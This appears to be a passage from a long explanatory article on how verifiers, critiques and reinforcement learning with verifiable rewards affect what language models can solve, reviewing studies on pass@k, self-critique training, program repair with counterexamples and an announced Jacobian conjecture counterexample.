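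The paper's method, VGB, takes a random walk through the possible partial answers. At each move it can add a token or delete the last one, with probabilities that depend on the value estimates. A low estimate late in the answer can therefore lead it to undo an earlier choice. If the estimates are always within a fixed factor of the truth and the check on the finished answer is exact, VGB samples correct answers in nearly the right proportions. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, not exponentially.

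The estimates can therefore be quite inaccurate, but they must still identify every prefix that cannot be completed, because an estimate within a fixed factor of the truth must be zero whenever the true value is zero. Identifying these prefixes is the hard part of problems such as knapsack.

### Scores that give a direction

Some scorers can indicate how to change an answer as well as how good it is. If the score varies smoothly with the numbers in the answer, we can calculate its gradient, which is how fast the score changes with each number. Botta and colleagues compare their analysis to optimization theory, which distinguishes methods that can access only a function's value from those that can also access its gradient.

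Suppose an answer x consists of 1,000 numbers, and the scorer compares them with a hidden target t:

f(x) = −Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)².

If a verifier only accepts close matches, finding the target is almost hopeless. Given the score, 1,001 queries are enough, one for a starting point and one after changing each number in turn. Given the gradient, whose entries are −2(xᵢ − tᵢ), one query is enough, because adding half the gradient to x gives t exactly. Neither case is selection, because the scorer's output reveals the target without anyone having to propose it first.

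Image generators use gradients in a similar way. A diffusion model starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts it toward a plausible image. To get an image of a dog, one can add guidance from a classifier that estimates the probability that an image shows a dog. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | dog) = log p(x) + log p(dog | x) − log p(dog).

The last term does not depend on the image x, so the best direction is the sum of two gradients, one from the generator toward plausible images and one from the classifier toward dogs.

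Real classifiers make mistakes, and following the gradient can lead directly to them. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of the gradient raises the score by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a dog, this multiplies the odds by about 22,000, although a person would hardly see a difference. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, so random sampling would almost never find this error.

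The generator's part of the sum limits the damage by favoring plausible images. If the classifier's part has too much weight, the images can become distorted or too similar to one another. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for moving away from the base model serves a similar purpose. Most verifiers in RLVR give no direction, because a small change to a program or proof usually leaves the verdict the same or reverses it.

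### An answer that was easy to check and hard to find

The Jacobian conjecture shows that an exact outcome verifier may help little in finding an answer. It concerns maps made of polynomials, such as one that turns three numbers into three others. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map can be reversed nearby. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the problem to 1939.

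In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credits Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map, which turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

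- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the map's determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos and colleagues' computer-checked verification is dated July 20, the same day as the announcement.

Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map, because the map must satisfy many more conditions than it has coefficients to adjust. Its three polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree up to 18, and 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients must be zero for it to be constant. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients. Even if every coefficient had to be a whole number from −12 to 12, which is enough for this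 map, there would be about 10^503 maps to try. A process verifier could shorten the search, but mathematicians have no quick way to tell whether a few coefficients can be extended to a counterexample.

The check does not contain the idea that makes the example less mysterious. Tao explains the idea by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can be factored this way in three ways, so three inputs give the same output. The rest of the construction turns this multiplication into a map from three numbers to three numbers.

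Mathematicians worked out this explanation afterwards, so it does not show how the counterexample was found. Van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that, apart from the use of AI, it was not at all clear how the counterexample was found. He then shows how one could find a counterexample with elementary mathematics and no AI. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture was still open when Tao wrote, although candidate counterexamples in two dimensions are even easier to check.

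## Checks that return counterexamples and critiques

A failed check often gives information about the error as well as a verdict. A test suite can report the input on which a program went wrong, and a teacher can explain where a solution fails. If the candidates are fixed in advance, this information only helps to find the right one sooner, but a model that reads it and writes a new answer changes the set of candidates.

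### Counterexamples as a faster filter

Lu's program-repair experiment uses a fixed list of candidate programs. Each program takes eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them in pairs, like a knockout tournament, until one output is left. This takes seven nodes, each applying AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1), so there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible programs. The starting program uses AND at every node, and the task is to change the operations until the program matches a hidden table of the correct outputs for all 256 input combinations. Two simple search procedures propose the programs, and no language model takes part.

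Both procedures go through the candidates in the same order. The blind one submits each candidate in turn and uses only the verdict. In the other, when a candidate fails, the verifier also returns a counterexample, which is the first input the candidate got wrong. The procedure stores these counterexamples and skips every later candidate that gets one of them wrong.

A version with four inputs, three nodes and 27 possible programs shows how much this helps. Suppose the correct program gives 1 when the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1. The all-AND program fails on the input 0, 0, 1, 1, where it gives 0 instead of 1. To give 1 there, a program needs OR or XOR at the final node, and AND or OR at the node that combines the last two inputs. Only 12 of the 27 programs meet both conditions, so this counterexample rules out 15 programs, while a bare fail would have ruled out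 only the all-AND program.

Lu ran 36,864 paired comparisons, covering two program sizes, two sets of editing permissions, 16 orderings and every solvable target. With eight inputs and all seven nodes editable, counterexamples cut the average number of verifier calls from 1,094 to 10.42. Identifying one program among 2,187 takes log₂ 2,187, or about 11.1 bits, so the procedure gained about 0.01 bits per call without counterexamples and about 1.1 bits with them.

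The two procedures still solved exactly the same targets. A correct program is right on every input, so a true counterexample never rules it out. The feedback procedure therefore skips only wrong candidates and ends with the same program as the blind one. If the list contains no correct program, neither procedure can find one. The saving is also smaller than it looks, because the feedback procedure still goes through the same candidates, but checks most of them against its stored counterexamples instead of submitting them.

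Changing the permissions had a different effect, because a stricter rule could make a target impossible to solve however good the feedback was. Under this rule, the search could edit only the four nodes that read the inputs, which left 81 possible programs, all with AND at the final node. Suppose the target gives 1 when the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1, so that it gives 1 on the input 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. All 81 programs give 0 on that input, because AND, OR and XOR each turn two 0s into a 0, so the second half of the program gives 0 and the final AND does too.

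Once the search is allowed to edit every node, it can solve the task by changing the final node to OR. Allowing these edits expands what Lu calls the closure frontier, the set of tasks for which the rules permit an acceptable answer. It gave the search no information about which program was correct, and even with counterexamples, it increased the average search from 5.56 calls to 10.42.

The selection claim fits this experiment in one respect, since every solution was on the list from the start. But all 11.1 bits that identified the solution came from the verifier's hidden table.

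### Feedback that changes the candidates

A language model samples its answers rather than working through a fixed list. When a critique f is added to its prompt, the model draws its next answer from p(y | x, f) instead of p(y | x), where x is the question and y the answer. This can make a very unlikely answer likely. The example model that gets a 20-digit sum right once in a million attempts might succeed often when its prompt includes a note to add the numbers in blocks of five digits.

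Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, use feedback in this way to get around a limit on selection. If all the initial answers are wrong, even a perfect verifier cannot pick a correct one. Their method has four steps:

1. Before looking at any answer, the system fixes a list of criteria, such as conforming to the specification. People wrote the main ones, and the model adds others for each problem.
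2. The model judges each initial answer on each criterion as satisfied, violated or unknown, and picks a winner.
3. If no answer scores well, or too many judgments are unknown, the model writes three more answers with the help of these judgments. It repairs the winner, repairs the runner-up and tries a new approach.
4. The system discards duplicates and programs that fail the public tests. The model then chooses between the original winner and the new answers.

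The same model fills every role and has no access to reference answers or private tests. Tomihari and Ichikawa compared this method with one that only selects from the initial answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B each solved. The first three benchmarks test programming, and the others test scientific, mathematical or general reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gemma, selection only | Gemma, with repair | Qwen, selection only | Qwen, with repair |
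|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 87.6 | 88.9 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 95.7 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| MBPP | 81.8 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.7 | 85.8 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.3 | 80.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 |
| AIME | 76.7 | 76.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| AMC | 97.5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| MATH-500 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 89.2 | 88.6 |

Repair did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, tied in four and did worse in three. Most of the differences are small. The largest, on GPQA Diamond, is eight questions out of 198.

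When all five initial answers to a LiveCodeBench problem were wrong, no method of selecting among them could have solved it. Gemma solved 18 of 117 such problems and Qwen solved 7 of 215. But Gemma also gave wrong final answers to 18 problems for which it had a correct initial answer, so its total of 938 out of 1,055 only equals what perfect selection from the initial answers would have achieved.

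These recoveries do not prove that the critiques helped, because the model also got three more attempts. If each attempt had about a 5.4 percent chance of success without feedback, three would solve 15.4 percent of the problems, which is Gemma's recovery rate. The new answers could also be up to twice as long as the initial ones. Tomihari and Ichikawa report no comparison with extra attempts made without feedback.

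Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, provide better-controlled evidence. They had Qwen3-8B revise its solutions to difficult math problems for up to 20 rounds, and told it truthfully after each round whether the solution was correct. In one condition, the only feedback on a wrong solution was a standard sentence saying it appeared incorrect. In another, an untrained copy of the same model also wrote a critique, which raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. The verdicts were accurate in both conditions, so the gain came from the content of the critiques.

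They also compared revision with sampling fresh attempts and choosing one the verifier accepted. With the same number of attempts, revision did better for the base model but not for a model already trained with ordinary RLVR. They attribute this to the RLVR model never having learned to use feedback.

### Whose knowledge a critique carries

A verifier that writes a critique is also a generator. It can suggest a step that appears in none of the candidates, and when it does, it is doing more than selecting. Whether the import claim holds here depends on where the content of the critique comes from.

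The data processing inequality gives a limit. Suppose the same model M writes both the answer y and the critique f, and let r be anything the critic sees that the generator does not, such as a reference solution or a test log. The critique depends only on M, x, y, r and some random numbers. If X is what the model needs to learn, then

I(X; f | M, x, y) ≤ I(X; r | M, x, y).

If the critic sees nothing extra, the right-hand side is zero, so the critique adds no information in Shannon's sense. It can still make the model's existing knowledge easier to use, as in the comparison with true verdicts. If the critic sees a reference solution, the critique can pass on anything in the solution.

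Wu and Raghunathan's main method, self-trained verification, uses this difference. A model that cannot find the flaw in a wrong solution often can when it is also given a correct one, because it only has to compare the two. One copy of Qwen3-8B acts as a teacher that receives the problem, the attempt and the reference solution. Another copy, the student, receives only the problem and the attempt. The student writes critiques, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's. Training also rewards the student for correct verdicts. After training, the student works without reference solutions.

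In one example, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are the numbers from 1 to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The generator answered 1,010, based on the assumption that the sequence approaches the plain average of the starting terms. The correct answer is 1,347, because later starting terms are included in more of the averages and so count for more. The untrained verifier accepted the wrong answer. The trained verifier rejected it and identified the plain-average assumption as the mistake, but its critique gave no method for finding the right value, which the generator still had to work out.

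The trained verifier's critiques are not always sound. In another example, it called a figure of 140 hours wrong and then arrived at 140 hours itself.

Even so, they helped. On problems that the base model solved at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20 percent of the time, the trained verifier raised accuracy after the final round from 20.6 to 27.4 percent. On problems the base model had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5 percent. Without a verifier, Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 17.8 percent on the first group and 2.7 percent on the second. On the hardest set of science questions, accuracy was 1.5 percent without verification, 2.1 percent with an untrained verifier and 21.0 percent with a trained one. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped much less on the mathematics problems.

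The reference solutions are the outside data here, in the ordinary sense of the term. The teacher has access to them, and its critiques pass some of their content to the student. Like the answer key in the pens example, they supply computation rather than information, but the model could rarely have produced them itself. The training carries over to the test problems as a skill at finding mistakes, because the verifier is never given the reference solutions to those problems.

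Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained verifier to train a generator that had stopped improving under RLVR. The generator wrote a solution, received a critique, revised the solution, and earned a reward if the final version matched the answer key. Its accuracy on first attempts, with no verifier at test time, also rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on the hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 percent on the hardest. Continuing ordinary RLVR for the same number of steps brought no gain.

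Another experiment suggests that the reference solutions account for only a small part of this improvement. The generator wrote its own critiques during training, and no stage used reference solutions. Across both groups of problems, accuracy on first attempts was 23.7 percent at the RLVR plateau, 29.8 percent after training with self-written critiques and 31.2 percent after training with the trained verifier. About four fifths of the gain therefore did not need the reference solutions. Wu and Raghunathan credit most of the gain to the loop of critique and revision. The trained verifier made a larger difference when the model could revise its work at test time. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 43.3 percent with the trained verifier and 39.4 percent with self-written critiques.

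The answer key still determined the rewards in this experiment, so the loop was not closed. But the earlier RLVR run also used an answer key, and it stopped improving. A likely explanation is that when every first attempt at a problem fails, a critique can turn a failure into a success, so the attempts earn different rewards again and training can continue. A plateau under RLVR is therefore weak evidence that a model needs new outside data, since a different procedure may get more out of the data it already has.

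### Training on explanations of failed attempts

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a model only on its own accounts of its attempts. Qwen3.5-4B tries to fix a problem in a real software project, then writes four short accounts of what it got right or wrong. Training makes the model more likely to write these accounts, but does not directly train the actions it took in the attempt. The model does not see the accounts when it next tries a task, so any benefit must come from the change in its parameters.

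Training on explanations seems to favor correct steps over incorrect ones more than training on a single reward does. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the steps of recorded attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten rounds of training on explanations, 32 percent of the correct steps had become more probable, compared with 21 percent of the incorrect ones. After ten rounds of GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt the same credit, the figures were 44 and 45 percent.

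Light and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model on single tasks. On three of these tasks, all 64 attempts in the first batch failed, so GRPO would have had nothing to learn from. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75 percent on a task from the SymPy project, 3.29 percent on one from SymbiFlow and 0.73 percent on one from Django. The SymbiFlow run continued to 60 updates and reached 4.49 percent.

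These results do not show that the base model was unable to solve the tasks. A model with a constant success rate of 1.75 percent would fail 64 times in a row about 32 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29 percent would do so about 12 percent of the time. The base model could therefore already have had these success rates. The evidence of improvement is stronger for a fourth task, from the Pylint project, where the success rate rose from 2 in 64 attempts to 12 percent after 40 updates, but the base model could already solve that task occasionally.

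Whether the runs count against the import claim also depends on what the model sees when it writes an explanation. By default, it sees:

- the task description;
- a shortened record of its own reasoning, its actions and the output of the commands it ran;
- the changes it made to the code;
- the final verdict and part of the test log, which can include the names of failed tests.

A test log can reveal what a model's fix missed. In one example, a Python library failed when a user's data contained a field called `session`, because the library used the same name internally. The model fixed the clash in one function but missed it in another, `_get_or_create`. The log listed a failure in `test_no_name_conflict_on_get_or_create`. The model cited this failure in its explanation and concluded that it should have changed both functions.

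Light and colleagues don't say that the single-task runs departed from this default. If the model saw the test logs in those runs too, each explanation could include information from tests the model had not written. The runs would then show that feedback can start learning where verdicts alone cannot, but they would not show that a model can start learning without outside information.

In a separate experiment, Light and colleagues did remove the final verdict and the test log. They trained the model on 767 tasks and tested it on 500 others. After 20 updates, its score rose from 44.2 percent to 49.2 percent (246 of the 500 tasks), whether or not it had seen the verdict and log during training.

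The model still saw the output of programs and tests it had run itself. On the strict definition, that output is not an import, because it follows from code the system already has. Verdicts did affect the choice of training tasks, because Light and colleagues kept only those on which the untrained model succeeded at least once and failed at least once in three attempts. So the experiment does not show whether explanations written without test results would help on tasks the model never solves.

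Part of the gain may not depend on explanations. The model scored 47.0 percent on the same 500 tasks after training to imitate its own attempts, including the failed ones, and 46.0 percent after training on critiques by another model, GPT-6 Luna. With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain, but critiques from the other model gave no clear advantage.

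Light and colleagues suspect that the critiques helped less because the learner had not written them. Wu and Raghunathan saw a similar pattern with their verifier. Training the student to copy the teacher's critiques brought no gain, even though the teacher had seen the reference solutions. The student improved only when it wrote its own critiques and training adjusted them toward what the teacher would have written.

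## Measurements of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up with the trained one when both get enough attempts. Researchers can test this on public models by sampling both hundreds or thousands of times per question and comparing which questions each solves at least once. In most of these tests, the questions that only the base model solved outnumber those that only the trained model solved. Researchers still disagree about why, and about whether the trained model's gains are real.

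### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Much of the later work responds to this test. Most of the mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both models in a pair received the same prompts, without worked examples. Each model got up to 1,024 attempts per question on the smallest mathematics benchmarks and mostly 128 on the larger ones.

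The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate questions in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

The curves cross when training makes some questions easy and others nearly impossible. Suppose a base model solves each of ten questions 5 percent of the time, and training raises this rate to 90 percent on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. The trained model's pass@1 is 63 percent, up from 5 percent, but its pass@k cannot exceed 70 percent. The base model's pass@k exceeds 70 percent at 24 attempts and is close to 100 percent at 256.

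Yue and colleagues also list which questions each model solved. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, another base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. A program is very unlikely to pass unit tests by luck, but one new success in a finite sample is weak evidence of a new ability.

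A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to questions that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing questions that were easy to guess, they found that the base model had sound solutions for 5 of 6 questions and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck does not seem to explain most of these correct answers, though the AIME samples are very small.

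The sampling settings may explain part of the loss. Yue and colleagues discarded the least probable tokens at each step, which can remove more tokens from a trained model because its probabilities are more concentrated. To test for such an effect, they raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

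They then asked whether the trained model's solutions were already probable under the base model. They measured this with perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})),

where x is the question and y_t is the answer's token number t. Lower values mean that the base model gives the answer's tokens higher probabilities. For two randomly chosen AIME questions, Yue and colleagues collected 16 answers from each model. The trained model's answers had perplexities similar to those of the base model's more typical answers.

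The perplexity result is weak support for the conclusion that the base model's distribution already contained all the reasoning paths of the trained model. Because perplexity averages over tokens, a single step that the base model would take once in a million times raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4 percent. The test could therefore easily miss a new idea in the middle of otherwise ordinary text. It also didn't focus on questions that only the trained model could solve, where a new path would matter.

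Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts allowed per problem. This fits the import claim, since the new ability came from a teacher model. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with RLVR, so some of that ability may have originated in reinforcement learning. The two methods also used different training data.

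The size of the loss depends on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each of six RLVR algorithms. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 of 96.2 percent. The best reached 97.4 percent, six more problems than the base model solved. They then continued the GRPO run from 150 to 450 steps. On held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, pass@1 rose from 25.1 to 28.3 percent while pass@256 fell from 68.3 to 63.9 percent. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1 percent, so most of the loss came after step 150.

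### Gains and losses counted separately

A change in pass@k shows only the net effect of training. If a model learns to solve ten new questions but can no longer solve ten others, pass@k stays the same. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted the questions into four groups: solved by both the base and trained models, solved only by the trained model (gained), solved only by the base model (lost), and solved by neither.

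| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The first five models got 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 per question on other subjects. The OLMo model got only mathematics questions, with 256 attempts each.

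Losses exceed gains in every row, but chance could explain some of the differences. If a model very rarely solves a question, it may solve it in one batch of attempts and not in the next, even if training changed nothing. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, 175 of the 223 changes were losses, which is far too lopsided for chance. For the Phi-4 model, 23 of 39 were losses, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The OLMo result is also compatible with chance.

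Even a loss that isn't due to chance doesn't have to be permanent for a self-improving system. If the system keeps the old model, it can try both models on each question and solve any question that either one solves. This takes extra computation and requires a verifier to identify the correct answers.

Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the same dataset of about 103,000 problems, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8 percent and the supervised model 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, the supervised model reached 66.9 percent, the base model 63.2 percent and the DAPO model 55.2 percent. Supervised training matched or exceeded the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO fell below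 it on four.

A model's reach can therefore grow from the same starting model and the same questions. This result is what one would expect if outside solutions extend a model's reach efficiently. It doesn't show that supervised training makes better use of the same information, because worked solutions contain much more information than verdicts on the model's own attempts.

### Prolonged training and the tasks where reach grew

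Advocates of RLVR have objected that the early tests used training runs that were too short and too narrow. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team (Liu, Diao and colleagues) suspected that earlier runs had covered a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before real exploration could begin. They trained for much longer and reported new patterns of reasoning, but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

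ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the training uses GRPO with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and it periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the model. With a fixed reference, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, but after a reset the same factor can apply again. If each period between resets multiplied the odds by ten, six periods would multiply them by a million.

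Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. These puzzles gave the clearest examples of growth, but their totals in the table above do not include them. In one type of puzzle, the task is to color a network of 20 points so that no two connected points share a color. ProRL solved 88 percent of these on the first attempt and all of them within eight attempts. The base model solved none on the first attempt, 41 percent within 1,024 attempts and 90 percent within 4,096.

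ProRL also kept its lead on boxnet, a planning task. At the largest budget, 16,384 attempts, it solved 49 percent of the puzzles and the base model solved 35 percent. On arc_1d, where the model must find the rule behind changes to a row of digits, ProRL scored 68 percent and the base model 57 percent at 2,048 attempts.

Most of the other tasks fit the sharpening account. On a hard version of the coloring task, ProRL solved 96 percent of the puzzles on the first attempt and the base model solved 12 percent, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On leg_counting, ProRL solved 28 percent on the first attempt and the base model solved 4 percent, but within 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40 percent and ProRL only 30 percent.

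Some of ProRL's advantage could come from the format of its answers. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data and usually wrote answers in the form the checker expected, while the base model often did not. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions, extended the checker to accept other forms, and counted only the gains that remained. They suggest that training may have improved the model's ability to combine steps it could already perform separately, which would make rare complete solutions common, but they did not test this explanation.

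The base model's curves were still rising on the coloring task and boxnet when sampling stopped, so the model might have caught up with more attempts. The results therefore show only that reinforcement learning can increase what a model solves within a stated sampling budget.

### Whether correct answers come from correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that pass@k counts lucky answers as successes, and that these become more common as the number of attempts grows. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning before it, are correct. It uses the usual pass@k formula but replaces the number of correct answers with the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

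The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times. The study reported results under three rules, which required at least one check, most checks, or all checks to accept the solution.

The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is especially useful because those questions appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models were close on easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because Minerva contains many physics questions and free-form answers, while the training problems were all mathematics problems with whole-number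 answers.

They also explain how a verifier that checks only answers can improve reasoning it never examines. Let p be the proportion of attempts with correct reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning gives the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with probability β. For a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning,

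where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these averages are about +1.18 and −0.51. Training therefore favors correct reasoning whenever it leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. If a faulty shortcut happens to give the right answer more often, training favors the shortcut.

The theorem does not settle whether training extended the model's reach, since the trained model may only produce more often the good reasoning that the base model could already produce. The AIME results are better evidence, but they depend on the judge. If a base model reached 100 correct answers to a question through faulty reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepted 1 percent of such solutions, it would accept at least one about 63 percent of the time, making the base model look better than it is. The judge could also make the base model look worse than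 it is. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge might reject a terse but valid solution from the base model and accept a more detailed one from the trained model.

Luck also can't explain why the curves cross on programming tasks, where answers must pass unit tests. However, studies disagree on whether the trained model keeps its lead on these tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers of the AceReason-Nemotron models reported improvements for up to 1,024 attempts, with a persistent lead on the LiveCodeBench v6 benchmark. Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model and its base 2,048 attempts on 131 problems from that benchmark. The trained model solved 83 and the base model 84. Differences in the sampling budget and evaluation setup could explain the disagreement.

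Wen and colleagues' training run provides some evidence of new successes. They labelled training questions as hard if the base model failed all 64 attempts. During training, the average success rate on these questions rose, as did the proportion of correct answers with correct reasoning. But a model with a success rate of several percent can fail 64 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve many of these questions with more attempts.

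### Training past the point of usefulness

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the losses. For a question with success rate p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 256, this derivative is 256 when p is zero but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Once a model solves a question in one of eight attempts, further training on that question can make success more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256. The training also changes parameters that the model uses for other questions, which can eliminate rare successes on them.

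In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts per problem. Between the fifth and twentieth pass, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues then tracked 976 problems from three benchmarks that were not in the training data. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and failed on the other 265. After two passes through the data, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

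Some of these gains are probably sampling noise. If a problem's success rate has not changed, a single success is equally likely to come from the base model's 256 attempts or the trained model's, and five successes would all come from the trained model only about 3 percent of the time. Only 3 of the 38 final gains had five or more successes, and with so many problems, even these could be due to chance. But the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems five or more times, so the evidence for losses in this run is much stronger than the evidence for lasting gains.

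A second experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence of gains. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO gets no training signal from such problems because it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Their algorithm skips that subtraction and gives every failed attempt a reward of −1, which lowers the probability of the wrong answers and raises that of other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the difficult benchmarks they tested. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate.

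The verifier had rejected every answer used in these updates, so the model could not have improved by copying answers that the verifier had selected. This does not prove that the model learned to solve problems it previously could not solve, because a model can fail eight times on a problem that it is able to solve. If it has a 99 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail all eight training attempts about 87 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also ran each method only once.

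They turned the idea into a training method that gives the most weight to problems the model never solves in eight attempts and ignores those it solves four or more times. The trained model's pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, which is three more questions out of 30. Pass@1 also rose on every benchmark, including from 28.5 to 37.1 percent on OlympiadBench, although standard GRPO reached 39.6 percent there. Training can therefore improve first attempts without necessarily narrowing the model's reach. In this case, accepting a slightly smaller improvement in first attempts avoided most of the loss.

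The same study's main evaluation counts a response as correct if any of its boxed answers is right, not just the last one. This change raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, which suggests that some apparent failures came from how the model presented its answers. It also makes guessing easier, since a response can include several answers.

### Hard problems and forgetting

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that the choice of training problems matters. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to rely on what it learned early, even when a new task requires something different. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits from data in which some digits were much rarer than others. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for naming the right digit. It lost coverage, unlike a network that started from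 random settings.

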